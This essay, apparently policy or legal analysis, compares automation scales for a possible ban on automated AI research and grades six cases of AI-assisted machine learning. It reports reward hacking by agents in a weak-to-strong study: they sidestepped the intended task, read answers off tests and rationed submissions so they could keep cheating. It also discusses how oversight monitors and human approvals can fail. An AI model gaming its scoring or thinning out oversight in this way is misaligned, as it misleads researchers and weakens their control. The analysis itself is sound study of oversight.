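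How levels are assigned is a bigger problem for a ban. SAE assigns them by design intent, meaning what the manufacturer says a system is meant to do, rather than what it can do or how people use it. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer instead states the roles of the person and the system, based on how it designed, developed and tested the feature.

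In the driving levels, a "role" is the one the design expects, which may differ from what somebody actually does, and this leads to some odd-looking results. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle stays at Level 5. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has the role of the person ready to take over, just as the sleeping captain's autopilot stays in the same mode. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 is already at Level 4 during road tests, even with a test driver supervising and intervening. The 2026 edition keeps this definition of a role.

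A manufacturer can still be wrong about the level. For example, SAE says that a feature labelled Level 4 is really Level 3 if it occasionally relies on a remote operator to handle the fallback. Engineering documents, the owner's manual or the remote operators' job descriptions would be much better evidence of such a mistake than video of the car driving well or badly, because they show how the company meant the feature to work.

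SAE derives each role from both the car's design and the instructions to the user. Two companies could sell cars that drive equally well and correctly assign them different levels if only one tells its drivers to supervise. Companies can therefore choose a level partly for its legal effects, a problem driving regulators have already faced.

SAE's exclusion of strategic effort would matter even more in a laboratory. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere, but its level doesn't depend on who chose the destination. In the 2021 edition, SAE acknowledges that a ride-hailing fleet might automate its routes, timing and even destinations, within purposes the dispatcher sets, and none of this changes the level. In AI research, the equivalent of choosing a destination is setting the research direction. A law that closely copied the driving scale would grade how automatically a laboratory runs experiments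 and leave out who decides which ones are worth doing.

### Capability and autonomy

SAE advises against calling cars "autonomous". In law, autonomy means self-government, and SAE points out that even the most advanced driving system follows its users' commands. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind did use the word in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which sets out levels for AI in general. They hoped to give people a common language for the progress and risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, as the driving levels had done for cars.

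DeepMind researchers proposed two scales. The first grades a system's capability by comparing it with people. An "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one reaches at least the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the top tenth, and a "virtuoso" one the top hundredth. A "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The scale grades narrow and general ability separately, so a chess program can be superhuman at chess and have no general ability.

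The second scale grades autonomy by the AI's role when a person works with it. It starts at Level 0, with no AI, and has five levels above that. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent classifications published three years later, still lists those five levels under their original names.

| Level | How the person and the AI share the work | Examples from 2023 | Risks the level introduces |
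|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil, typing in a text editor | None beyond the existing ones |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Using a search engine or a grammar checker | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does something substantial, but only when a person calls on it | Having a model summarise documents or write code | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
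| 3: Collaborator | The two work as equals and settle goals and tasks together | Training with a chess program, socialising with AI characters | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does some of the parts | Using AI for scientific discovery, such as protein folding | Mass loss of jobs, widespread ennui, a decline in the sense that humans are special |
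| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Personal assistants that act on their own, which did not yet exist | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues associate misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, with the top level only. But Toner and colleagues think people lose understanding and time to react long before automation is complete, so a ban that took its threshold from DeepMind's table might start too late.

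Capability and autonomy are only loosely linked. Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, because a weak model cannot sensibly lead a project, but people may still use a strong model at a low level of autonomy. Morris and colleagues noted that even in a world of Level 5 vehicles, people might want to drive an ordinary car to learn, to take a driving test, for pleasure, or because the sensors had failed. Their table also includes a chess program that can beat any human player but serves as a training partner.

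An automation test depends on this separation between capability and autonomy. If strong models had to work alone, a limit on autonomy would amount to a limit on capability. Because they do not, a legislature can in principle let laboratories keep powerful models and restrict how they use them. But such a restriction is easy to undo, because a laboratory can move a strong model from consultant to agent by changing its instructions and removing a few requests for approval, which is much faster than making a weak model strong.

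DeepMind's levels are also harder to apply than SAE's, because the definitions rely on words such as "substantive" and "co-equal" and come with no list of questions. Morris and colleagues give protein folding as an example of Level 4. But a biologist who submits a protein's sequence to a prediction program and gets back a structure has called on an AI to do something substantial, which is the definition of Level 2. The program does not lead the biologist's project or set its goals. Someone impressed by the scientific result might still choose Level 4, because the AI did the part that no person could do.

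### The user's role

A newer scale, from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), starts by separating capability from autonomy. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement, and each level is named after the user's role. To show that developers can choose the level, Feng and colleagues follow one agent across the levels with the same model, tools and request, which is to help somebody understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

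At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code. At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.

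At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent makes the plan, carries it out over a long period, and asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to edit its work or take it over directly. At Level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent involves them only when it needs permission in specified risky situations. At Level 5 the user is an observer who can only monitor the agent.

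The difference between Levels 2 and 3 is unusually concrete for such a scale. An inspector could check in the software whether a user can edit the plan and take control of the work, which is much easier to agree on than whether a collaboration is "co-equal".

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent's agency depends heavily on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many powerful tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has a lot of agency but little autonomy. A ban that looked only at autonomy would treat the calculator agent as the more serious case, so the ban would also need to specify what the system is working on and what it can change.

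Their definition of a user would cause a more serious problem in a law. A user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a human or another AI system. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, the chatbot asks a specialist medical agent for help, and the chatbot is that agent's user. The definition suits engineers who build systems out of many agents, but under a law that used it, a laboratory could run a hundred agents at Level 1, the lowest on the scale, with another AI system as the operator of each and no person involved below the top. A statute that borrowed this scale would have to count only human users and grade the whole chain of agents together.

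Feng and colleagues suggest using the levels in autonomy certificates. A third-party governing body would issue a certificate to an agent's developer, setting the agent's maximum autonomy based on what it can do and where it operates. Other developers and their agents could consult the certificate to find out how the agent behaves. Companies could use certificates to assess risks or design safety frameworks, and engineers could use them to decide which agents to connect to each other.

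*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house AI agents by risk, already uses the scale's five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

The three scales are also easy to confuse, since each has a Level 3 and two of them use the same names for different things. On DeepMind's scale, a "consultant" is an AI at Level 2 that answers when a person calls on it. On the 2025 scale, the consultant is the person, whom the agent consults at Level 3. "Collaborator" is Level 3 on DeepMind's scale and Level 2 on the 2025 scale.

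### Who decides, and what would prove them wrong?

For a court, the most important differences lie in who has the authority to assign a level and what evidence could overturn it.

| | SAE International | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the level | A driving feature while it is engaged | A way of using AI for a task | The role that an agent's design gives its user |
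| Who assigns it | The manufacturer | Anyone who describes the use | The developer, checked by an outside body if certificates exist |
| What would show it to be wrong | Documents, instructions or staffing that give the person a different role | A record of how the person and the AI actually worked | Missing or extra controls, or trials in which the agent does not involve its user as the level requires |

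SAE's method largely avoids the problem of rater agreement because the manufacturer's rating normally stands. It also gives companies fair notice, since they know the level before the product leaves the factory and a customer's carelessness cannot put them in breach.

That bargain works better for cars than it would for AI research. A car maker states the level to buyers, who will rely on it, and can expect lawsuits if it tells them they may sleep in a car that needs a driver. An AI laboratory that builds a research system for its own use writes the instructions, decides whether to follow them, and keeps the records. Nobody outside relies on the label, so outsiders have little reason to challenge it. If the law punished high levels, the laboratory would say it intended a low one.

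Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, but they want to evaluate it separately from capability. They propose testing an agent as it works on a task with a user, instead of scoring it alone as the usual benchmarks do. An examiner could then see whether a supposed Level 3 agent consults anyone, or whether a supposed Level 4 agent asks before it takes a risky step. Tests cannot settle a level on SAE's scale, because the level there expresses what the maker intended. They could at least expose a false label on the 2025 scale, since an examiner can inspect an agent's controls and permissions and replay many kinds of task. However, an agent that behaves well in a trial may still behave differently at work.

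Even an honest trial would miss one common failure, in which the design requires a person to approve each risky action and the person approves every one within a second without reading it. The agent stays at Level 4 on the 2025 scale because its user is still the approver. The sleeping driver stays at Level 3 on SAE's scale for the same reason. On DeepMind's scale the agent could rise to Level 5, because that scale describes how people use the AI, and nobody is guiding this one.

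DeepMind's approach is therefore the closest to what a prohibition on conduct needs, and *Johnson* suggests that American courts are more comfortable with laws that judge what a defendant actually did. But DeepMind's boundaries are the least precise of the three, and it assigns nobody to apply them. A statute could take its questions from SAE, its checkable controls from the 2025 scale and its focus on actual use from DeepMind, but inspectors would then need access to the laboratory's logs as well as its designs.

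## What level does an AI-assisted machine learning project get on each scale?

Even if inspectors had all of a laboratory's logs and designs, and knew exactly which steps were done by people and which by machines, they would still have to turn those facts into a level of automation. Six cases, ranging from an everyday convenience to a project in which AI agents designed every experiment, show how much inspectors could disagree about the level even when nobody disputes what happened.

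### Six ways to share the work

Code completion is the least automated case. As a programmer types, a language model suggests the next few words or lines, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke, edit or ignore. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Researcher*, call a model used this way a typist, because it writes code without running it and the researcher reviews everything it writes.

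Hyperparameter search needs no language model. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The researcher gives each setting a range and picks a score, usually the loss, which measures the model's errors. A standard optimiser, using mathematics from the 1970s, trains the model with a few combinations of settings and fits a statistical curve that predicts the loss L(x) for any untried combination x. It then tries the combination with the largest expected improvement, which is the average of max(0, B − L(x)) over the curve's predictions, where B is the lowest loss so far. It adds the result to its data and repeats until the time or money runs out.

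In an example from Anthropic, a data pipeline (the chain of programs that cleans and delivers training data) fails. An agent finds the cause, fixes it and tests the fix, and an engineer decides whether to deploy it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar incident at the company, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Anthropic's model, Claude, a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

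In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released "autoresearch", which lets an agent experiment overnight on a small language model. The person writes a file of instructions in ordinary language. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), the agent may edit only the training code file, and a third file, which prepares the data, stays fixed so that the experiments remain comparable. The agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026). The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training. Garry's List, a website that covered the release, calculated that this allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night. In one run, the agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. Fortune (2026) reported a longer run in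 which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

A model can also supply the reward signal that trains its successor. In reinforcement learning, the new model writes several answers to a prompt, and an existing model scores each one against written criteria. A training program then adjusts the new model's weights, in the simplest version by α(r − b)∇log p, where r is the answer's score, b is the average score, α is the step size and p is the probability the new model gave to that answer. This makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. People write the criteria and start the run, but they read at most a sample of the answers.

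*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the most automated case. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak model had about half a billion parameters and the strong one about four billion. A method scored 0 if the strong model only matched its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The Claude copies reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

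Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which people chose the problem and the score, and gave each agent a deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. The agents then proposed ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and compared results on a shared forum. According to Anthropic, people's only meaningful role was setting the direction.

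### The grades

The scales need some adapting to fit these cases. Sheridan and Verplank's levels apply to a single decision, so the table starts with the decision the machine makes most often. In the stage model, "low" means people do most of the stage, "medium" means people and the machine share it, and "high" means the machine does it without people.

The driving levels apply to a machine learning project only by analogy. Changing code or settings corresponds to steering, judging results to watching the road, and dealing with a failure to the fallback. The limits that people set in advance correspond to the operational design domain. Choosing the research direction is not graded, just as the driving levels do not cover choosing a destination. Where the facts support a second grade about equally well, it appears after "or".

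| Case | Sheridan–Verplank | Stage model (acquire, analyse, decide, act) | SAE, by analogy | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 5: the editor inserts the text if the programmer accepts it; or 3: the text is advice the programmer may ignore | Medium, low, medium, low: it reads nearby code and proposes text, but runs nothing | 0: each suggestion lasts a moment, like emergency braking | 1: it automates routine typing; or 2: it writes substantial code |
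| Hyperparameter search | 7: it picks, runs and scores every trial, then reports | High, high, high, high: it gathers results, models them, picks a setting and trains | 4: it runs unwatched within set ranges and can skip a failed trial | 1: a person automates a routine part of the task; or 0: a curve-fitting program may not count as AI |
| Pipeline repair | 7: it picks and tests a fix, then reports; or 5: deployment waits for approval | High, high, medium, medium: it finds the fault alone, but the engineer controls deployment | 3: the engineer need not watch but must respond at the handover; or 2: the final check counts as supervision | 4: the AI leads the repair and the engineer makes one decision; or 2: the engineer calls on it for one substantial job |
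| Autoresearch | 7: it picks, tests and keeps or drops each edit, and leaves a log | High, high, high, high: nobody takes part overnight | 4: it runs unwatched, limited to one file and one score | 5: nobody guides it while it runs; or 4: the written instructions are guidance |
| Reward model | 8: it scores every answer, and people see scores if they look; or 1: people chose the criteria and it carries them out | High, high, high, high: training uses its scores automatically; or nothing under "decide", since it makes no research choice | 4: training runs unwatched on a fixed set of prompts; or 0: it only measures, like a speedometer | 1: it automates one part of training; or 5: nobody guides its judgments |
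| Research team | 7: the agents choose and run experiments, and logs record them; or 10: they also determine whether an experiment happens at all | High, high, high, high: the agents handle every experiment; or low under "decide", since people chose the problem | 4: the agents work for days in a sandbox; or 2: people have to catch their cheating | 4: people supply starting points; or 5: nobody guides the agents after that |

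Fifteen of the 24 cells contain two grades, including every cell in DeepMind's column. The two grades are sometimes far apart. A reward model is at DeepMind's Level 1 if the task is developing a new model, because it is then one tool among many, but at Level 5 if the task is judging answers. Both descriptions are accurate, and an inspector could assign either grade without misreading a log.

Oddly, the hyperparameter search gets the same grades as autoresearch on three of the four scales. A ban that began at Level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, or at Level 4 of the driving scale, applied by analogy, would cover these routine, long-standing searches. Raising the threshold above those levels would exempt autoresearch too.

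The optimiser picks numbers from ranges that a person wrote down, so the researcher knows every possible experiment before the search begins. The autoresearch agent writes code, and it can change the network's design or the training method in ways nobody listed. These scales mostly grade who makes the choice, not how wide the choice is. DeepMind's levels do separate the two cases, because an optimiser leads nothing, but an inspector has to judge that without guidance from the scale. A company's lawyers could make a case that autoresearch is an unusually flexible optimiser.

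The reward model creates the opposite problem. It changes its successor's weights many thousands of times, which is about as directly as one model can influence another, but no human or machine makes a research decision in the process. A law that regulated only the deciding stage could therefore miss the reward model entirely. Errors in its scores can pass into the new model without any failed experiment to reveal them. The weak-to-strong project studied a similar arrangement, and Anthropic notes that in the worst case the strong model ends up only as good as its weak teacher.

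### Loops inside loops

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of loop. Research consists of short cycles inside longer ones, and people often run the long cycle while a machine runs the short one. Autoresearch has a single Sheridan–Verplank grade in the table only because the table considers the overnight loop. The grade falls steadily for decisions further out:

| Decision in Karpathy's project | Who makes it | Sheridan–Verplank level |
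|---|---|---|
| Which change to the code to try next | The agent | 7 |
| Whether to keep the change | The agent, by comparing scores | 7 |
| Whether to apply the kept changes to a larger model | Karpathy, using the agent's list | 4 |
| What to improve, and how to measure it | Karpathy | 1 |

In 2024, researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* distinguished, in their own work, the high-level planning of research directions from the detailed planning of experiments. But levels of automation do not always follow this division. Zimmer and colleagues note that even a fully autonomous system can delegate parts of its work to less autonomous components, and that researchers may use several degrees of automation in one project.

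A statute could include a rule for combining the grades of a project's loops. If the rule took the highest grade, an ordinary hyperparameter search would push an otherwise human project to Level 7. If it took the lowest, it would exempt the research team, because people chose its problem. An average would need weights, and it is hard to say how much the choice of a problem should count relative to 700 choices of experiment.

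The weak-to-strong project provides some evidence that the outer loop matters, even though people spend so little time on it. Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without separate starting points. Those agents soon converged on similar ideas, such as having the model learn from its own predictions. They made much less progress, although Anthropic reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. The starting points, which were a few vague sentences from people, therefore made a large difference. Both teams would get nearly the same grades on every scale, because the agents ran the experiments in the same way.

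When the researchers controlled the agents in more detail, requiring them to propose ideas, then plan, then write code, the results got worse. That gives a laboratory a practical reason to keep people in the outer loop only, and it would weaken any assumption that a good project naturally keeps people involved throughout.

### Many agents, moving goals and new work

The scales describe one person working with one machine, or a small crew running a plant. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. The company says it screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion screening decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. That is over 370 decisions a second, so people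 cannot be making most of them.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an action that waits for a person's approval is at Level 5. If a program gives the approval instead, the level is at least 7 unless someone can still step in. An inspector who saw only a log of approvals could easily assign the wrong level.

Even when human approval is real, the ten levels don't account for how often requests arrive, which matters more when many agents share a supervisor. If an engineer supervises 20 agents and each asks for permission every ten minutes, a request arrives every 30 seconds on average, which leaves little time to read code. Each agent still gets the same level as it would if the engineer supervised only that agent.

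Research goals also change during the work. Pilots usually know where they are supposed to land, but researchers often discover halfway through that they have asked the wrong question. Zimmer and colleagues note that research rarely pursues one objective fixed from the start, because people reformulate their conjectures and respond to unexpected results. In their system, the researcher and the agent agree on a plan, and the agent then runs experiments for hours or days, refining and expanding the plan as it goes. The researcher occasionally reads its report and adjusts the priorities.

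By the third day of a project, it may be unclear who set the current goal. An inspector who reads the original instructions will conclude that the researcher did, while one who reads the latest task list may conclude that the agent did. Suppose an agent is assigned to investigate a slow training run, decides that the data are at fault and spends a night rebuilding the dataset. It has moved from doing an assigned job towards choosing which job to do, which is the difference between Levels 7 and 10, although nobody changed its permissions.

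The levels start from a person working alone, but sometimes there was no human task to automate. According to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors in the company's systems a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody was going to spend that long on it, so Claude did not take over anyone's job.

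An inspector could still grade the 800 fixes as if a person might have made them. That seems reasonable if the law is concerned with people's control over AI systems, because somebody has to understand the changed code no matter who would otherwise have written it. It would make less sense if the law measured automation by the work machines had taken from people. The choice also affects any calculation of how much of a company's work is automated.

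### No road and no steering wheel

The driving levels depend on two ideas that have no proper counterpart in research, the operational design domain and the fallback. An automated car can detect that it is about to leave the motorway it was designed for. Autoresearch has similar limits on a small scale, since its agent works on one file, with five minutes per experiment and one score. These limits are clear because Karpathy built the project around them. Most research has no such limits, because it tries to find out what works in conditions that nobody has mapped.

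The analogy with driving fails for the weak-to-strong agents. A car's software would have to warn the driver at the end of a motorway, but the agents' methods came with no warning about where they would stop working, and people learned the limits by running more experiments. The agents developed their methods on a dataset of chat responses, and people then tried the two best methods elsewhere. One scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. When the team adapted one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their adaptation was partly the cause.

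*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific work, offers the closest thing to a domain for research. It argues that how much autonomy is credible depends on the field. Autonomy can be higher where a computer can run and check the results quickly, and must be lower where claims depend on laboratory work, slow validation or ethical judgment. This is useful for comparing machine learning with medicine, but less so within an AI company, where most of the work is code and the survey would therefore allow more autonomy.

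Level 5 is also meaningless in a laboratory, and none of the six cases gets it. SAE defines the level by the roads a typical driver could manage, and there is no comparable list of questions a typical researcher could answer.

The fallback requirement is harder to apply to machine learning. A car that switches itself off in traffic can kill someone, so a Level 4 system has to be able to find a safe place to stop. A training program that crashes usually wastes some money and harms no one. If stopping counts as a safe fallback, nearly any program that halts on an error can qualify for Level 4, which is why a 1970s optimiser is graded so high.

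The dangerous failures in research may produce no crash. In the weak-to-strong project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, an agent found that it could run the code against tests and read off the right label. These shortcuts raised the scores, so the failures looked like success.

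Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often the agents could submit answers for scoring suppressed the cheating only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated anyway. People detected and disqualified the false results. This is comparable to a driver watching the road, so the table allows Level 2 for the team, although nobody supervised the experiments as they ran. A Level 3 car warns its driver to take over, but the team received no such warning.

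Taking over would be difficult in any case. A driver who grabs the wheel already knows how to drive and can see the road, but someone taking over from nine agents would first have to understand their code, their results and the reasons for their latest experiments. That could take days, and some of the methods are strange even to specialists. Zimmer and colleagues describe intervention in their own system better, treating occasional review and correction as a normal part of highly autonomous research, whereas a driver who takes the wheel ends the automated part of the trip.

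Anthropic records how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude during a task. It reports that this rate has fallen steadily for a year, including on the most open-ended work, and takes this as evidence that Claude's code works. That probably explains most of the fall, but the rate would also drop if busy engineers checked less carefully. A regulator would therefore need to know how much of Claude's code the engineers read before treating the rate as a measure of safe automation.

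### What each scale gets right

Sheridan and Verplank's levels are most useful when somebody authorizes an action. To apply them, an inspector has to name the decision and ask what happens if the person does nothing. In the pipeline case, software settings would usually show whether a fix waits for the engineer's approval (Level 5) or goes live unless the engineer objects (Level 6). A rule about large training runs or deployments could rely on that difference, even though the scale is little help in assessing the thousands of smaller choices that led up to the request.

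The stage model gives more information than any single number could. In the pipeline case, it shows that the engineer no longer finds or diagnoses the fault but still controls the outcome. In autoresearch, it shows that people do nothing inside the overnight loop. Anthropic found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the execution decisions. Describing that work as "60% automated" would not show which of the two people still did.

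However, the model has no stage for choosing the question. It begins when someone already knows what information to look for. A fifth stage for setting the direction would fill this gap, but it would not distinguish the hyperparameter search from autoresearch, because people set the direction in all six cases.

SAE's scale deals best with code completion, which stays at Level 0 however good the suggestions are. A ban on automated research would need a similar exemption, and SAE's requirement that the system act continuously and respond to events is a reasonable starting point for drafting one. The operating domain could also be useful if the law made laboratories declare one. An inspector can check whether an agent has permission to edit one file or the whole code base, and whether it can change the program that scores its work. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the agents'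 sandboxes to protect the scoring, but some agents still found ways around the intended task.

DeepMind's levels come closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether AI is doing the research. They put the optimiser near the bottom and the autonomous agents near the top, as most researchers would. But they assign levels by role, and an engineer and a prosecutor would describe the same system's role differently.

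None of the four scales measures whether people still understand the work. Karpathy's introduction to autoresearch opens with a joke set in the future, in which the agents claim to have reached the 10,205th generation of the code and nobody can tell whether they are right, because people can no longer understand it. In March 2026 a person could wake up, open the one file the agent had edited and read what it had done. The grades in the autoresearch row would be the same in the 10,205th generation if the agent were still choosing, testing and keeping its own changes.

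## Which scales have been made for AI research, and do raters agree on them?

The ten levels were designed for undersea robots and the driving levels for cars, while DeepMind's levels cover AI of every kind. Other scales describe the work of building models. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?*, published in 2021 by Dakuo Wang and colleagues, split a data-science project into 10 stages and 43 smaller tasks and described five levels of automation. The team asked 217 people who do such work which level they would want at each stage. The answers varied with the stage and the respondent's job, and Wang and colleagues concluded that users' needs gave no reason to automate the whole process.

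In the same year, Shubhra Kanti Karmaker Santu and colleagues sorted automated machine learning (AutoML), software that builds predictive models with little help from a specialist, into seven levels. A system ranks higher as it takes over more steps of the job. Near the bottom it supplies ready-made algorithms, further up it also compares and tunes models, and at the top it would formulate the prediction problem itself. Because the scale counts steps, a hyperparameter search sits near the bottom, whereas it reached Level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Both works appeared before language-model agents could plan and run experiments.

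### Epoch AI's six levels

Epoch AI designed its June 2026 task list for the newer kind of work. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho compiled it from the literature and from brainstorming. Anthropic writes the list's ratings, which run from 0 to 5, as AL0 to AL5. In paraphrase, the rubric is:

| Level | The AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work as before |
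| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Does large chunks | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5 | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

The two columns usually rise and fall together, but they can point to different levels. Suppose an agent writes all the code for an experiment while a researcher reads every change and chooses each next step. Doing most of the task fits AL4, but working under close direction fits AL3. AL1 and AL2 differ mainly in how useful the AI is. A rater therefore has to weigh usefulness, share of the work and human control, and the rubric has no rule for when these conflict.

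Denain and colleagues called their ratings subjective and saw plenty of room for better methods, such as internal benchmarks. They also raised two problems that would affect any law that copied their list. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos summarising key results. Future systems might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A list based on what people do now would miss those methods, which are what a legislature would most want to cover.

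The six cases are a little easier to place on this rubric than on the older scales. Code completion is at AL2, or AL1 for a programmer who rarely accepts a suggestion. Pipeline repair fits AL4 well, because the agent does most of the job from a short request and an engineer approves the result. Autoresearch is at AL5 overnight, or AL4 if reading the log in the morning counts as supervision. The research team is at AL4 because people caught the cheating, or at AL5 because they did little else. A reward model is at AL5 for scoring answers and perhaps AL3 for training the new model. The hyperparameter search is at AL5 if a curve-fitting program counts as AI, and at AL0 if it doesn't. A ban that began at AL4 would cover four of the six cases on at least one reading, plus the hyperparameter search if a court decided that it was AI.

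### One number, several meanings

Other recent scales use similar numbers for quite different arrangements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts closed-loop work at Level 3. On Epoch AI's rubric such work belongs at AL5, or at AL4 if somebody approves the results at the end. A 2025 survey by Tianshi Zheng and colleagues, *From Automation to Autonomy*, has only three levels, which it calls tool, analyst and scientist. Level 3 on six scales looks like this:

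| Scale | What Level 3 means |
|---|---|
| SAE International | The car drives itself in limited conditions, and a person must be ready to take over |
| Morris and colleagues | The person and the AI work as equals |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent plans and does the work, and consults its user |
| Zheng and colleagues | The AI carries out the main stages of research by itself |
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | Research runs in a closed loop |
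| Epoch AI | The AI does large chunks while a person directs it closely |

*AutoResearch AI* and the team behind ZGCM-1, which also published a scale for AI research in 2026, each divide the range in yet another way. The ZGCM-1 team applied its scale to its own project and rated individual tasks from L2 to L4. These ratings are more informative than a single grade for the project, but the team was judging its own work and decided where each task began and ended.

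A careful drafter could avoid this confusion by writing out the definition instead of the number. The confusion is more dangerous in a treaty or a disclosure rule, where two companies could both report that their research is "at Level 3" even though one of them runs it without people.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic rated its own research on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a post for Korean users of the programming library PyTorch, credits *Measurements* to Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the company's Anthropic Institute. Outside experts attended a workshop to look for weaknesses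 in the proposals.

Anthropic calls the first measure its R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Anthropic sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It arranged these in a tree of 542 categories, or nodes, with 378 at the lowest and most specific level, an average of about 40 tasks for each of those 378. Claude then investigated how the tasks were done and how much of the work AI did, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

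The results for August 2026 were:

| Level | Share of the measured work |
|---|---|
| AL5 | None |
| AL4 | 26% |
| AL3 | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Under 10% |

The AL3 figure follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The share at AL4 had been under 1% in February 2026.

These shares matter for where a legislature could draw a line. A ban on everything from AL3 upwards would have outlawed more than nine-tenths of the work Anthropic measured, and a ban on AL5 would have outlawed none of it. Only a line at AL4 would ban some of the company's current work and leave most of it legal. A bill drafted in February with a line at AL4 would have seemed to its sponsors to be aimed at future work, but by August it would have covered a quarter of the company's research.

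The index is the best public measurement of its kind, but several of its features would need attention before a regulator relied on it. Some reports give the 26% as a share of work and others as a share of tasks, and the two can differ widely. If AI leads a thousand small repairs and people lead ten month-long projects, nearly all the tasks are automated but most of the effort is not. The sample could also miss the most automated work and make AL5 look rarer than it is, because people mention their own work on Slack, but an agent that finishes a job for another agent may leave no record there.

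The AL5 figure also depends on what counts as human involvement. People did little but set the direction of the weak-to-strong project, which sounds very much like "little or no human involvement", yet Anthropic's judge found nothing at AL5 in August. The July sample may not have included a similar project, or the judge may count choosing the problem as enough involvement to keep the work at AL4.

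The level of supervision is just as hard to determine. At AL4, a person supervises and approves the output. Engineers do that for their own tasks, and Anthropic also runs monitors that examine what agents have already done. According to IT之家, those monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of them reach a person. If engineers came to check their own tasks that rarely, the work would shift from AL4 to AL5 without any change in the tools or instructions, and a judge reading Slack messages might not notice.

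The level also does not match the fear behind it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry as a move from AI that "collaborates" to AI that "leads", with systems making weightier decisions such as which direction research should take. But an AI can lead a task without directing any research. An agent that cleans a dataset from a one-line request is at AL4, though it does not decide what the dataset is for. The 26% therefore does not show how much direction-setting Claude does. A separate figure for tasks that involve such decisions would be far more useful to a legislature.

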